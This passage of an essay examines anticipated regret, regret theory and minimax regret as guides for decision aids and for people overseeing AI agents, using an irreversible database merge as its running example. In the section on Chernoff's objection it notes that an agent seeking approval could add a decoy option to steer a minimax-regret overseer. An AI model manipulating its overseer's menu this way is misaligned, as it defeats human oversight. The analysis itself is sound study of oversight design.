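# Anticipated regret as a design principle for decision support and AI oversight

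## What anticipated regret is and how it could guide a decision

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out worse than an alternative the person could have taken. Someone who packs an umbrella because they imagine regretting it if they got wet is acting on anticipated regret. Economists began building the idea into models of choice in 1982, and psychologists were studying the feeling at about the same time. Both mostly wanted to explain how people choose. Later came the more practical idea that, if people already take the regrets they foresee into account, drawing their attention to those regrets might help them decide. *Anticipated regret* (2018), an encyclopedia article by the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg, suggests that interventions can build on people's wish to avoid regret.

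The design principle is that a decision aid, an AI assistant or a person supervising an AI system should list the foreseeable regrets before anyone acts. Whether this is a good idea depends a lot on what regret is, and the everyday word covers several things that a designer has to distinguish.

### Regret and its neighbours

*A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) defines regret as an emotion of self-blame that people feel when they realise or imagine that they would be better off now had they decided differently. This comparison takes some imagination, and children seem to develop the capacity for regret only at around seven.

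Loss alone meets neither condition. If hail flattens a farmer's crop and the farmer could not have saved it, the farmer has nothing to regret. People can also feel regret without a loss. A football fan who wins a bet may still wish they had staked more.

Fear is easy to confuse with anticipated regret because both concern the future. An airline passenger in heavy turbulence fears something that none of their decisions caused. The passenger feels regret only on thinking, "I should have taken the train."

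People feel disappointment when an outcome is worse than they expected, and regret when they think another choice would have turned out better. In an example Zeelenberg and Pieters take from the psychologist Janet Landman, the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth, and the child is disappointed while the parents regret the lapse. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reports a study that asked people to recall an episode of one emotion or the other and rate it on nine-point scales. The urge to kick oneself averaged 7.11 for regret and 5.16 for disappointment, while powerlessness averaged 5.84 for regret and 7.08 for disappointment. Among unhappy customers of a service, regret was associated with switching to another provider and disappointment with complaining.

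Guilt overlaps with regret much more. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, gave 50 people a story about leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. In one version the reader trips over them and breaks a foot, and in the other the reader's mother does. Guilt was 5.32 out of 10 when the reader got hurt and 7.76 when the mother did, while regret did not differ significantly (6.28 and 7.16). So people feel guilt mainly over harm to others, but regret over harm to themselves or others. When a person supervising an AI system gives a bad approval, much of the harm will fall on other people, and a list of regrets can include that harm.

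### A merge that nobody can undo

The argument from here on uses a single example. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself, is ready to merge a company's two customer databases tonight. Nobody can reverse the merge once it has run. The overseer, the person who can approve, change or stop the agent's action, has three options, and the payoff of each depends on whether the merge is sound.

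| Option | Merge is sound | Merge is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +100 | −400 |
| Test first | +70 | −30 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 |

One can read the middle row as a test that catches any fault but loses 30 to staff time and delay. A sound merge then goes ahead late and is worth 70, and a faulty one never runs.

An overseer who cares only about the average payoff needs one more number, the probability *p* that the merge is sound. On average, approving is worth 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*), or 500*p* − 400. Testing is worth 100*p* − 30, and cancelling is worth nothing. Cancelling is best when *p* is below 30%, approving is best when it is above 92.5%, and testing is best in between.

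"Regret" also has a second meaning, which involves no feeling and can be calculated from the table. Measured regret is the payoff of the best available option in a given state of the world minus the payoff of the option chosen. If the overseer approves and the merge is faulty, the best option would have been to cancel, so the measured regret is 0 − (−400) = 400. If the overseer cancels a sound merge, it is 100. If the overseer chooses testing, it is 30 whether the merge is sound or faulty. Software can compute these figures, and decision theorists have built formal rules on such comparisons, including regret theory and minimax regret.

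Felt regret, the painful feeling that another available choice would have turned out better, need not match the calculated losses. Suppose the overseer cancels a sound merge. The company loses 100, but nobody will know unless someone later runs a test, so the overseer feels no regret. Customers' complaints, by contrast, would reveal a faulty merge. Zeelenberg and Pieters hold that people anticipate regret mostly when a decision is difficult and important and they expect to learn quickly how both the chosen and the rejected options would have turned out. The overseer would therefore probably imagine losing 400 on a faulty merge much more vividly than losing 100 by cancelling a sound one.

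Anticipated regret occurs before a decision, unlike experienced regret, which follows it. Researchers disagree about whether anticipated regret is a feeling at all. The emotion theorist Nico Frijda classed it as a prediction about a feeling, a "virtual emotion", while Zeelenberg and Pieters think it counts as an emotion once the prospect of regret affects how the person feels now. Anticipated and experienced regret seem to be linked. In a study by Camille and colleagues that Zeelenberg and Pieters describe, patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, chose between gambles and then learned what the rejected gamble would have paid. They showed no regret afterwards, and they seemed to choose by expected value alone, without taking possible regret into account.

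### Regret for acting and regret for holding back

Approving a faulty merge would cause action regret, and cancelling a sound one would cause inaction regret. Psychologists long thought that action regret was clearly stronger. In their standard example, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982), two investors each lose $1,200 on the same stock, one after switching into it and the other after deciding to keep it. *Regret Aversion in Reason-based Choice* (Connolly and Reb, 2011) reports that 95% of respondents thought the investor who switched would feel more regret.

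That figure depends partly on how the question was asked. Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?*, the business school's account of seven experiments by Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi, reports that most people chose "they feel the same" when that answer was offered. Expected regret also depends on earlier outcomes. Zeelenberg and three co-authors asked how much a football coach would regret a defeat after changing the team or leaving it unchanged. Respondents expected more regret from the coach who made changes if the team had been winning, and from the coach who made none if it had been losing.

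In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their inactions more in the long run. One of their studies asked 32 people about their biggest regrets, and 84% were more troubled by something they had failed to do. In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023), Richardson and Gilovich asked 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum a similar question. Of those asked about the last few days, 58% were more troubled by an action. Of those asked about their whole lives, 49% were more troubled by an inaction, which is no different from an even split. The replication therefore found the same shift with time, but a much weaker one, and no large majority for inaction.

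The more common kind of regret is also not necessarily the more intense. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) surveyed 500 New Zealanders about the greatest regret of their lives. Of these, 54% named an inaction, but those who named an action felt slightly more intense regret (6.27 against 5.71 on a nine-point scale). That difference nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for other features of the decision.

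None of this would let a designer leave out either kind. A one-sided list names only the regrets of acting, and a two-sided list also names the regrets of not acting. For the merge, a two-sided list might read:

- If you approve and the merge is faulty, you will regret not testing it, because nobody can restore the damaged customer records.
- If you cancel and the merge was sound, you will regret giving up everything it would have gained.
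- If you test and the merge was sound, you will regret the delay.

A one-sided list would contain only the top line. It would resemble the list from a premortem, in which people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why.

### A bad outcome and a bad decision

Theories that tie regret to outcomes alone have trouble explaining the football coach example, since the team loses in every version. In *Regret in Decision Making* (2002), Connolly and Zeelenberg addressed this with decision justification theory, which splits felt regret into two parts. Outcome regret depends on how the result compares with a reference point, often what the rejected option would have given, though it may be the status quo or another person's result. Self-blame regret depends on whether the person thinks the decision was justified. A coach with a losing team has a good reason to make changes, so a defeat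 after changing the team brings less self-blame.

Either part can occur without the other. Zeelenberg and Pieters take an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which a guest leaves a party slightly drunk, drives home safely and regrets it the next morning. The decision was poor even though nothing bad happened. An overseer who approves the merge unread at eleven at night and gets lucky is in the same position. An overseer who studied the agent's plan for an hour and approved a merge that then failed would still regret the bad outcome in full, but would have less reason to blame themselves.

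Some justifications, like the coach's, fit only one setting, but careful thought seems to work as a justification nearly everywhere. Connolly and Reb cite their own study of how people judged mothers whose vaccination decisions for their babies had turned out badly. People expected less regret from mothers who had thought the decision over, consulted several doctors and gathered information than from those who had decided casually. This complicates the design principle, because going through a list of regrets is itself a sign of careful thought. The list could therefore make an overseer feel less regret about a bad merge without making the merge any less likely to go wrong.

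It also seems to matter whom the justification is for. Connolly and Reb describe experiments on the decoy effect, in which people shift towards one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. In a choice between two job offers, asking people to think about the regret they would feel after a poor choice removed the effect entirely. A later experiment told some people that they might have to explain their choice to others. This did not change the effect in one task and strengthened it in another. Apparently, people will give others "it beats the third option" as a reason even though it would not satisfy them privately. An overseer who lists possible regrets for an audit file may therefore reason quite differently from one who lists them to think through the decision.

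The evidence for the self-blame part is mixed. In the survey by Towers and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of justification was associated with only 0.16 points less regret on the nine-point scale. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) challenges it more fundamentally. In two experiments with 336 people each, participants read about a woman making an important career decision. When circumstances forced her into the option she did not want, they attributed high regret to her whether things turned out well or badly, and neither her responsibility nor the justifiability of her choice made a difference. This counts against treating free choice as a strict requirement for regret, though it may show that people stretch the word to cover sorrow over a path that was closed to them. The finding is relevant to oversight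 because overseers with a deadline and an impatient manager do not always choose freely.

### What people do about regret

Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that people manage regret both before and after a decision, and group the methods by whether they focus on the decision, the alternatives or the feeling. Before deciding, people can focus on the decision by gathering more information, choosing the option that is easiest to justify, handing the responsibility to someone else or putting the decision off. They can focus on the alternatives by keeping the choice reversible or making sure they never find out how the rejected option would have done. They can also prepare themselves to feel regret. Once they regret a decision, they may undo it, switch to the alternative, find excuses, talk down the option they missed, look for a silver lining or deny that they regret anything.

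Zeelenberg and Pieters call this part of their theory conjectural, because few researchers had studied the methods systematically. Avoiding news of how the rejected option turned out has better support than most. In experiments they describe, people choosing between a safe and a risky gamble tended to pick the one whose result they would hear either way. When that was the risky gamble, avoiding regret meant taking more risk. Regret aversion, which is giving up some expected benefit to reduce possible regret, therefore differs from disliking risk.

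In the overseer's case, these methods affect the company very differently. Testing the merge improves the decision. Passing it to a colleague shifts the blame but doesn't change the databases. Cancelling the merge and never learning whether it was sound may spare the overseer from feeling any regret, at a cost of 100. Keeping the choice reversible would be attractive, but that isn't possible here. A list of regrets might prompt any of these responses, and its author can't control which.

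### The argument in five premises

The case for the design principle needs five claims to be true.

1. **The regrets that matter are foreseeable.** Before the merge runs, someone can name the ways in which the overseer might later wish to have chosen differently. If the real trouble comes from a fault that nobody thought of, the list will miss it.

2. **Foreseen regret tracks a real loss.** The overseer's dread of approving should reflect damaged customer records, and should grow and shrink with the damage. Dread of looking foolish in front of colleagues is a poorer guide.

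3. **Listing the regrets changes decisions.** Some overseers who read the list must choose differently from how they would have chosen without it. Otherwise it is paperwork.

4. **The changed decisions are better, and not merely more cautious.** Suppose the merge has a 95% chance of being sound. Approving is then worth 75 on average, testing 65 and cancelling nothing. A list that moves the overseer from approving to testing costs 10, and one that frightens the overseer into cancelling costs 75. Either would be overcaution, meaning the rejection or delay of an action whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. With a 70% chance the same move from approving to testing is a large improvement, from −50 to +40.

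5. **An AI can make the list well enough, and people will use it well.** The AI has to find the regrets that matter for this particular merge and leave out the padding, and the overseer has to read the list with some thought, on the fortieth approval of the week as well as on the first. The other four claims could all hold for a list written by a thoughtful colleague, and the principle could still fail as a piece of software.

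## Regret theory: choosing as if regret were a cost

Regret theory offers a formula for how much an overseer should count foreseen regret against the expected payoff. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it in 1982, and David Bell published a very similar model the same year. They were responding to expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, in which a person gives each outcome a value, or utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. People often don't choose that way. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) suggested that their choices may only seem to contradict the theory, because describing an outcome by money alone leaves out any regret that comes with it.

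### The formula

Suppose someone must choose between A and B, and the payoffs depend on which of several states of the world turns out to be the real one. Regret theory compares the options within each state. Subtract B's payoff from A's, apply a function *Q* to the difference, multiply by the probability of that state, and add up the results. The person chooses A if the total is positive:

*p*₁*Q*(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *p*₂*Q*(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + … > 0

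(Strictly, the differences are between utilities. For the merge, the payoffs can stand in for them.)

*Q* always increases, so a bigger advantage counts for more. It is also skew-symmetric, meaning that *Q*(−*x*) = −*Q*(*x*), so a lead of 30 counts as much for A as it would for B. Without this condition, the answer could depend on which option is called A.

The last condition introduces regret aversion. For regret-averse people, *Q* is convex for gains: it gets steeper as the difference grows, so a difference of 200 counts for more than twice as much as a difference of 100. Because of the symmetry, this magnifies both the pleasure of having chosen much better and the pain of having chosen much worse. If *Q* is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as expected utility.

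Suppose the merge has a 5% chance of being faulty, and the overseer is choosing between approving it and testing it first. Approving is worth 30 more than testing if the merge is sound (100 against 70) and 370 less if it is faulty (−400 against −30). The measured regret of approving a faulty merge was 400 earlier because cancelling was also an option. The table compares a linear *Q* with one that squares each difference and keeps its sign.

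| Approve minus test | Sound (95%) | Faulty (5%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in payoff | +30 | −370 | |
| Linear *Q*, times probability | +28.5 | −18.5 | +10 |
| Squared *Q*, times probability | +855 | −6,845 | −5,990 |

The overseer approves with the linear *Q* but tests with the squared *Q*. Only the sign of the −5,990 matters; its size doesn't measure anything.

The squared *Q* makes the overseer much more cautious about approving. Approving now beats testing only if the chance of a fault is below about 0.65%, instead of 7.5%. At 5%, though, approving still beats cancelling, because 0.95 × 100² is 9,500 and 0.05 × 400² is 8,000. The theory counts the 100 that a cancelled sound merge would have earned even if the overseer never finds out about it, but real overseers may well not count it in that case.

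### Choices the theory was meant to explain

Expected utility theory has trouble explaining why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, because a utility function that makes someone pay to avoid risk will not normally make them pay to take it on. Regret theory can explain both purchases. Suppose insurance costs 10 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000, while a lottery ticket costs 10 and has a 1% chance of winning 1,000. Compared with not buying, the buyer of either is 10 worse off in 99% of cases and 990 better off in 1%, so under regret theory anyone who buys one should buy the other. With a squared *Q*, they would pay up to about 91 for either, which is nine times its average value.

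A more famous puzzle comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences, since the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

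To see how regret could produce it, let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. In the first choice, taking the certain million has a 10% chance of leaving someone 0.2 worse off than gambling and a 1% chance of leaving them 1 better off. With a linear *Q*, the million scores −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01, so they gamble. With a squared *Q*, it scores −0.004 + 0.01 = 0.006, so they take the million. In the second choice, if a separate draw decides each lottery, the squared *Q* favours the chance of $5 million, which matches what many people choose.

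This explanation depends on the two lotteries being drawn separately. A single draw of 100 numbered tickets could instead decide both, with tickets 1 to 11 paying $1 million in one and tickets 1 to 10 paying $5 million in the other. The state-by-state differences would then be the same as in the first choice, and the Allais pattern should disappear. Expected utility theory predicts no such change, because each lottery has the same prizes and probabilities as before, so this is a good way to test regret theory. The size of the prizes matters too. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) note in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* that experiments with smaller sums than Allais's millions do not always find the pattern.

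The theory was also meant to explain preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. For example, the options might be a 60% chance of £8, a 30% chance of £18 and a certain £4. Someone might choose the £8 bet over the £18 bet, the certain £4 over the £8 bet, and the £18 bet over the certain £4, so that their preferences form a circle. They chose the £8 bet over the £18 bet, yet they value the £8 bet at less than £4 and the £18 bet at more than £4.

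### Preferences that go round in a circle

Regret theory allows such circles even when the options differ only in which payoff they give in which state. In this example, the three states are equally likely.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each act gives an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, so under expected utility theory a person should not care which they get. But regret theory compares the acts state by state. The differences between X and Y are −1, −1 and +2, which a squared *Q* turns into −1, −1 and +4. Their sum is positive, so the person chooses X. By the same arithmetic, they choose Y over Z and Z over X. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z.

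The standard objection is that such a person is a "money pump". Suppose they hold Y, and a trader offers to swap it for X for a small fee, then X for Z, then Z for Y. They accept each time and end up with Y again, having paid three fees. With the squared *Q*, they would accept any fee below about 0.24 per swap. At 0.2 per swap, they lose 0.6 for certain on each circuit, and Y is worth only 2 on average.

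One reply, which Humphrey (1998) makes in *Non-transitive Choice*, is that breaking transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for someone to become a money pump, because they could recognise what the trader is doing and refuse. This seems right, though it does more to show that alert people can avoid exploitation than to defend their preferences.

The better reply is that the objection assumes each act has a fixed value of its own, whereas in regret theory an act's value depends on the alternatives. If someone cares what they gave up, it is reasonable for them to compare outcomes state by state. Their preference for X over Y then describes only what they would do when X and Y are the only options, and doesn't settle what they should do when Z is also available. For this reason, *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) extended the theory to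 choices among more than two acts. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) derived a version of it from axioms much like those the statistician Leonard Savage had used for expected utility, but without transitivity. In that version, the preference between two acts can depend on what else is available. Someone who sees the trader's whole plan is choosing among X, Y and Z together, and because the three acts are symmetrical, they have no reason to pay for any of them.

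This reply works for a person who can see every option at once, but less well for someone who sees them in pairs, as a decision aid might well present them. If a regret-averse client compares two of these acts and then compares the winner with the third, the act introduced last always wins. The merge decision doesn't have this problem, because the squared *Q* produces no cycle of preferences among approving, testing and cancelling at any probability of a fault. With more options and more states, a designer would do better to show all the options together.

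### What the experiments found

Early experiments seemed to confirm that people's choices depend on how payoffs line up across states, but Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects*, pointed out that rearranging the payoffs had also changed how many separate states each prize appeared in. People may give a prize more weight when it is listed twice, with a 30% chance each time, than when it is listed once with a 60% chance. This effect, called event-splitting, can occur without regret. When Starmer and Sugden tested the two explanations separately, they found that event-splitting accounted for most of the apparent regret effects. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects*, confirmed this in a further experiment.

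Event-splitting could distort a list of regrets. If an AI system breaks "the merge is faulty" into lost records, duplicate invoices and angry customers, the overseer may give the fault more weight even though it is no more likely. But splitting doesn't always have this effect. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) discusses an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger in which people valued a lottery with a 40% chance of 30 and a 60% chance of 20. Presenting the 60% as two 30% chances of the same prize left their valuations essentially unchanged.

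The evidence for circular choices has held up better. In his 1998 experiment, Humphrey gave 80 people at the University of Nottingham sets of three choices like the one with £18, £8 and £4, and played out one of each person's decisions for real money. Regret aversion allows circles in only one direction. In sets where every prize appeared the same number of times throughout, so that event-splitting could not produce a circle, between 7.5% and 16.3% of people made circular choices in that direction, and at most 2.5% did so in the other. Raising the average value of the bets by 75% made little difference to how often people made circular choices.

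The asymmetry is real, but around seven in eight people chose consistently. The asymmetry may also depend on how the choices are displayed. The economist David Harless had found that signs of regret disappeared when he stopped lining up the payoffs in columns, which made them harder to compare. Humphrey still found circles without full columns, and concluded that regret theory combined with such framing effects fitted the results best.

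None of this gives the shape of *Q*. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2010) measures it directly, using 55 students in Barcelona, one of whom was excluded for not understanding the task. The experimenters first found amounts of money that were equally spaced in utility for each student. For example, a student might choose between a bet paying €20 or €16 and a bet paying some larger amount or €11, with a one-third chance of the first payoff in each. The experimenters adjusted the larger amount until the student was indifferent, which happened at €34.60 on average. They then replaced the €20 with the student's own amount and repeated the procedure to produce a series of amounts. Each increase in the series made up for getting €11 instead of €16, so each had to be worth the same to the student.

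They could then measure how large a difference had to be to balance a single step that was more likely. When the single step had a 75% chance and the larger difference a 25% chance, the larger one had to count three times as much to balance them. If *Q* were linear, the larger difference would have to be three steps long. But 1.7 steps were enough in one measurement and 2 in another, so large differences counted disproportionately. The best-fitting curves raised the difference to the powers of 1.89 and 1.73, not far from the squared *Q* in the merge example. Utility itself was almost exactly linear in money. Event-splitting cannot explain the result, because no prize appeared in two states of the same bet.

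This is probably the best evidence for regret aversion of the kind the theory describes, but it has weaknesses. Before measuring *Q*, Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped seven students whose answers did not fit regret theory, and a few more for apparent errors, which left 42 and 46 in the two measurements. They report that stricter or looser cut-offs would not have changed their conclusions. Prospect theory, the leading alternative to expected utility, would predict much the same answers, because it holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. The study included one extra question, with even odds, to distinguish the two theories. The remaining students' answers did not differ significantly from what regret theory predicts, but they were also not very far from what prospect theory would allow.

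Individual results were also noisy. By one measure, 37 students had a convex *Q* in the first measurement and only 4 had a concave one, and 34 had a convex *Q* both times. But the correlation between students' exponents in the two measurements was only 0.02, or 0.15 by rank correlation. It seems possible to tell that someone is regret-averse, but not how strongly.

Other predictions have had less support. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, also found that most people were regret-averse. They expected such people to take risks when the chance of winning was small and avoid them when it was large, which is roughly how the theory explains why people buy lottery tickets, but their participants did not show this pattern.

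The most recent experiments return to the question of whether the alignment of payoffs matters. Much of the new interest came from salience theory, in which people pay too much attention to payoffs that stand out from the alternative in the same state. Like regret theory, it implies that alignment matters. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, examined two kinds of choice that had seemed to support salience theory, one of them Allais's. They found no consistent effect of alignment once they controlled for event-splitting. Their later paper, *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), did find an overall effect, but it ran in the opposite direction to both theories, and a minority of participants produced it. In the example with X, Y and Z, such people would choose Y over X, because Y is slightly better in two of the three states.

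These results make regret theory hard to accept as a general account of how people choose between gambles. They are weaker evidence about regret in decisions like the overseer's, because a student choosing between bets for a few pounds has little to blame themselves for, and the formula doesn't include blame or justification.

### Advising a regret-averse client

If a client really is regret-averse, a human or AI adviser could treat that as a preference to respect or as a mistake to correct.

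Bell's argument favours respecting the client's wish to avoid regret. If a bad result would leave the client miserable for months because they could have avoided it, that misery is a harm that a table of money payoffs leaves out. A client spending their own money might reasonably give up 10 on average to test the merge and have peace of mind, just as people pay more for insurance than it returns on average.

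The overseer's position is different because it is the company that loses the money when the overseer acts to avoid regret. Suppose the chance of a fault is only 1%. Approving is then worth 95 on average and testing 69, but an overseer with a squared *Q* still tests. Over a hundred such merges a year, the company gives up 2,600 so that its overseer can avoid a regret that would arise about once. The formula can't separate the company's loss from the overseer's discomfort. The payoffs already include the 400 lost on a faulty merge, and convexity then gives that loss more weight. This is a problem for the premise that a list of regrets will lead to better decisions and not just more cautious ones.

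The adviser would also need to know how regret-averse the client is. At a 1% chance of a fault, testing is the better choice with an exponent of 1.89, but approving is better with an exponent of 1.73, even though both estimates came from largely the same students in the same sessions. An estimate for a single client would be much more uncertain. The client may also mispredict how much regret they would feel, and the adviser's recommendation would then rest on that mistake.

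Advisers often infer a client's utilities from the client's choices between gambles. If they assume expected utility, they can mistake regret aversion for risk aversion and build it into every later recommendation. Bleichrodt and colleagues' method avoids this by measuring utility separately from *Q*. An adviser could then keep the client's utilities and use a linear *Q*.

When a client's own money or health is at stake, it seems best for the adviser to make the recommendation with a linear *Q* and then state what the client would give up to avoid regret: "Testing leaves you 10 worse off on average, but it protects you from a 5% chance of ending up 370 worse off." The client can then decide whether that is worthwhile. For an overseer acting on a company's behalf, the adviser should correct for regret aversion by default. If a faulty merge would do harm that the −400 leaves out, such as driving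 away customers, the right response is to change the −400. If the company wants to give up more on average to avoid rare disasters, it can make that a policy instead of leaving it to each overseer's feelings about being wrong.

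## Minimax regret: choosing without probabilities

An overseer may have no good way to estimate the chance that the merge is faulty, perhaps because the agent is new or nobody has merged databases like these before. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The overseer finds the largest measured regret each option could bring, then chooses the option with the smallest maximum. Leonard Savage suggested the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald.

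This table sets out the measured regret of each option for the merge.

| Option | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Test first | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancel | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An overseer who follows the rule tests the merge. In a choice between two options, regret theory approaches minimax regret as *Q* becomes so steep that only the largest difference matters.

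### Three rules and three answers

In his book, Wald studied a different rule, maximin, which compares only the worst payoff of each option. The worst payoffs are −400 for approving, −30 for testing and 0 for cancelling, so an overseer who follows maximin cancels. They would still cancel if a sound merge earned a million, because that gain is not the worst payoff of any option.

Approving has the highest expected value when the chance of a fault is below 7.5%, and testing has the highest from 7.5% to 70%. Minimax regret selects testing, so it gives up no expected value in that second range. But if the agent has a long record with faults in only 1% of its merges, approving is worth 26 more on average than testing, and minimax regret still selects testing because it ignores the record.

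Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that it can also give strange answers that aren't cautious at all. Suppose the company might go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to the merge, and would then lose 5,000 if the overseer had approved the merge and 5,001 otherwise. Maximin now favours approving, only because doing so reduces the loss in bankruptcy by 1. Regret in that scenario is only 0 or 1, so minimax regret still favours testing.

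Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Using the probabilities to minimize expected cost would have given 0.325, only 0.004 less than minimax regret.

### Manski's case for the rule

Much of the modern interest in minimax regret comes from the economist Charles Manski, who studies how to choose medical treatments and public policies from incomplete evidence. The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the minimax approach as the most used in theoretical work on policy choice since a 2004 article by Manski.

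Nobody can observe how patients would have done on a treatment they didn't receive, so the evidence often gives only a range. More data of the same kind doesn't help. In an example from Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the records of three clinicians put the chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three groups of patients have the same chance, it must be between 50% and 60%.

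Suppose a standard treatment's survival rate is between 50% and 60%, while a new treatment's could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Maximin favours the standard treatment because its worst case is better (50% against 30%). Minimax regret favours the new one, because choosing it could lose at most 30 percentage points (30% against 60%), while choosing the standard treatment could lose 40 (50% against 90%). A health service that can split its patients between the treatments can reduce its maximum regret further. If it gives the new treatment to four patients in seven, its overall survival rate will be at most about 17 points below that of the better treatment.

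One could instead assign probabilities within each range and maximise the expected survival rate. Manski (2019) replies in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that people often have no credible basis for such probabilities. Statisticians have proposed defaults, but they disagree about which to use, and the choice affects the decision. Maximum regret, by contrast, has a plain meaning, the largest loss in survival that could result from not knowing the truth. Minimax regret also takes account of evidence. In a randomised trial with groups of equal size, it comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better, whereas maximin ignores the results.

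The case for minimax regret is strongest when there is too little evidence to estimate probabilities. An overseer who has seen the agent carry out 200 similar merges should probably use that record to estimate them.

### An option that nobody chooses

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised what is still the main objection. Suppose the agent offers a fourth option, merging every database in the company's group, which would gain 600 if the merge is sound and lose 900 if it is faulty. The best payoff for a sound merge rises from 100 to 600, which changes the regret of every other option.

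| Option | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Test first | 530 | 30 | 530 |
| Cancel | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Merge every database | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The overseer now approves the original merge without a test, even though that merge hasn't changed and the overseer doesn't take the new option. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom requiring that adding an option not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Expected value satisfies the axiom. An overseer using expected value might well decide to merge every database, but adding that option would never change how they ranked approving against testing.

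An agent seeking approval could exploit this. With the same loss of 900, any gain between 470 and 1,000 would have the same effect. The fourth option could also lead the overseer to cancel, if it instead gained 200 from a faulty merge and lost 400 on a sound one. Anderson and Zachary prove that whenever one option is strictly the best in some scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax-regret choice.

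Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which network improvements to start each year. Anderson and Zachary are concerned about how the rule affects firms that bid for public contracts. In one of their examples, a planner considers three projects and selects only Y. If project Z had never been proposed, the planner would have selected both X and Y, so the firm behind X loses its contract because of a rival bid that also fails.

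Minimax regret can also produce cyclic preferences. Applying it to each pair of the acts X, Y and Z from the discussion of regret theory gives the same cycle as a squared *Q*.

Defenders of the rule have questioned whether the axiom deserves so much weight. Manski notes that Chernoff gave no argument for it beyond a feeling that a reasonable rule should satisfy it, and the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that one can't judge such axioms without knowing the context of the decision. Manski judges a violation of the axiom by whether it makes anyone worse off. When the rule gives a single answer, that answer is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. But this guarantee is weak. Approving, testing and cancelling are all undominated, so it doesn't protect the overseer against the agent's fourth option.

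A weaker axiom, from economist Jörg Stoye, is more useful in practice. Under it, a new option can't change the minimax-regret choice if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this condition in its version of the rule. An option to gain 90 or lose 900 would therefore not change the overseer's choice, and a designer only has to check options that would be best in some state.

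Adjusting the formula can't fully remove the problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that minimises a continuous function of the regrets and satisfies the axiom is equivalent to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. A decision aid that uses minimax regret therefore needs some control over the menu. The menu should include only options the overseer could carry out, and the agent whose plan is under review shouldn't be able to add any.

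### From one rule to thousands of futures

The choice also depends on which states are on the list. Suppose we add a state in which the test misses a fault. The company then pays 30 for the test and loses 400 on the merge, so testing has a regret of 430. The largest regret is now 430 for testing, 400 for approving and 100 for cancelling, so the rule selects cancelling. It would do so even if the test missed only one fault in a million. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner is setting a few continuous quantities, such as the capacities of power lines, a handful of scenarios usually determines the answer. Planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore get an answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of scenarios.

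Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the ability to draw up a realistic list of states as the main way intelligence matters to a decision. A list that is too short leaves out real dangers, while one that is too long includes states that people already know enough to rule out. The case for listing regrets depends on the same ability, because its Premise 1 is that the important regrets are foreseeable.

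Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed Robust Decision Making, which covers far more states and does not let any single one determine the choice. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle.

1. **Structure the decision.** The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they are considering, what they are uncertain about and a computer model that connects these.

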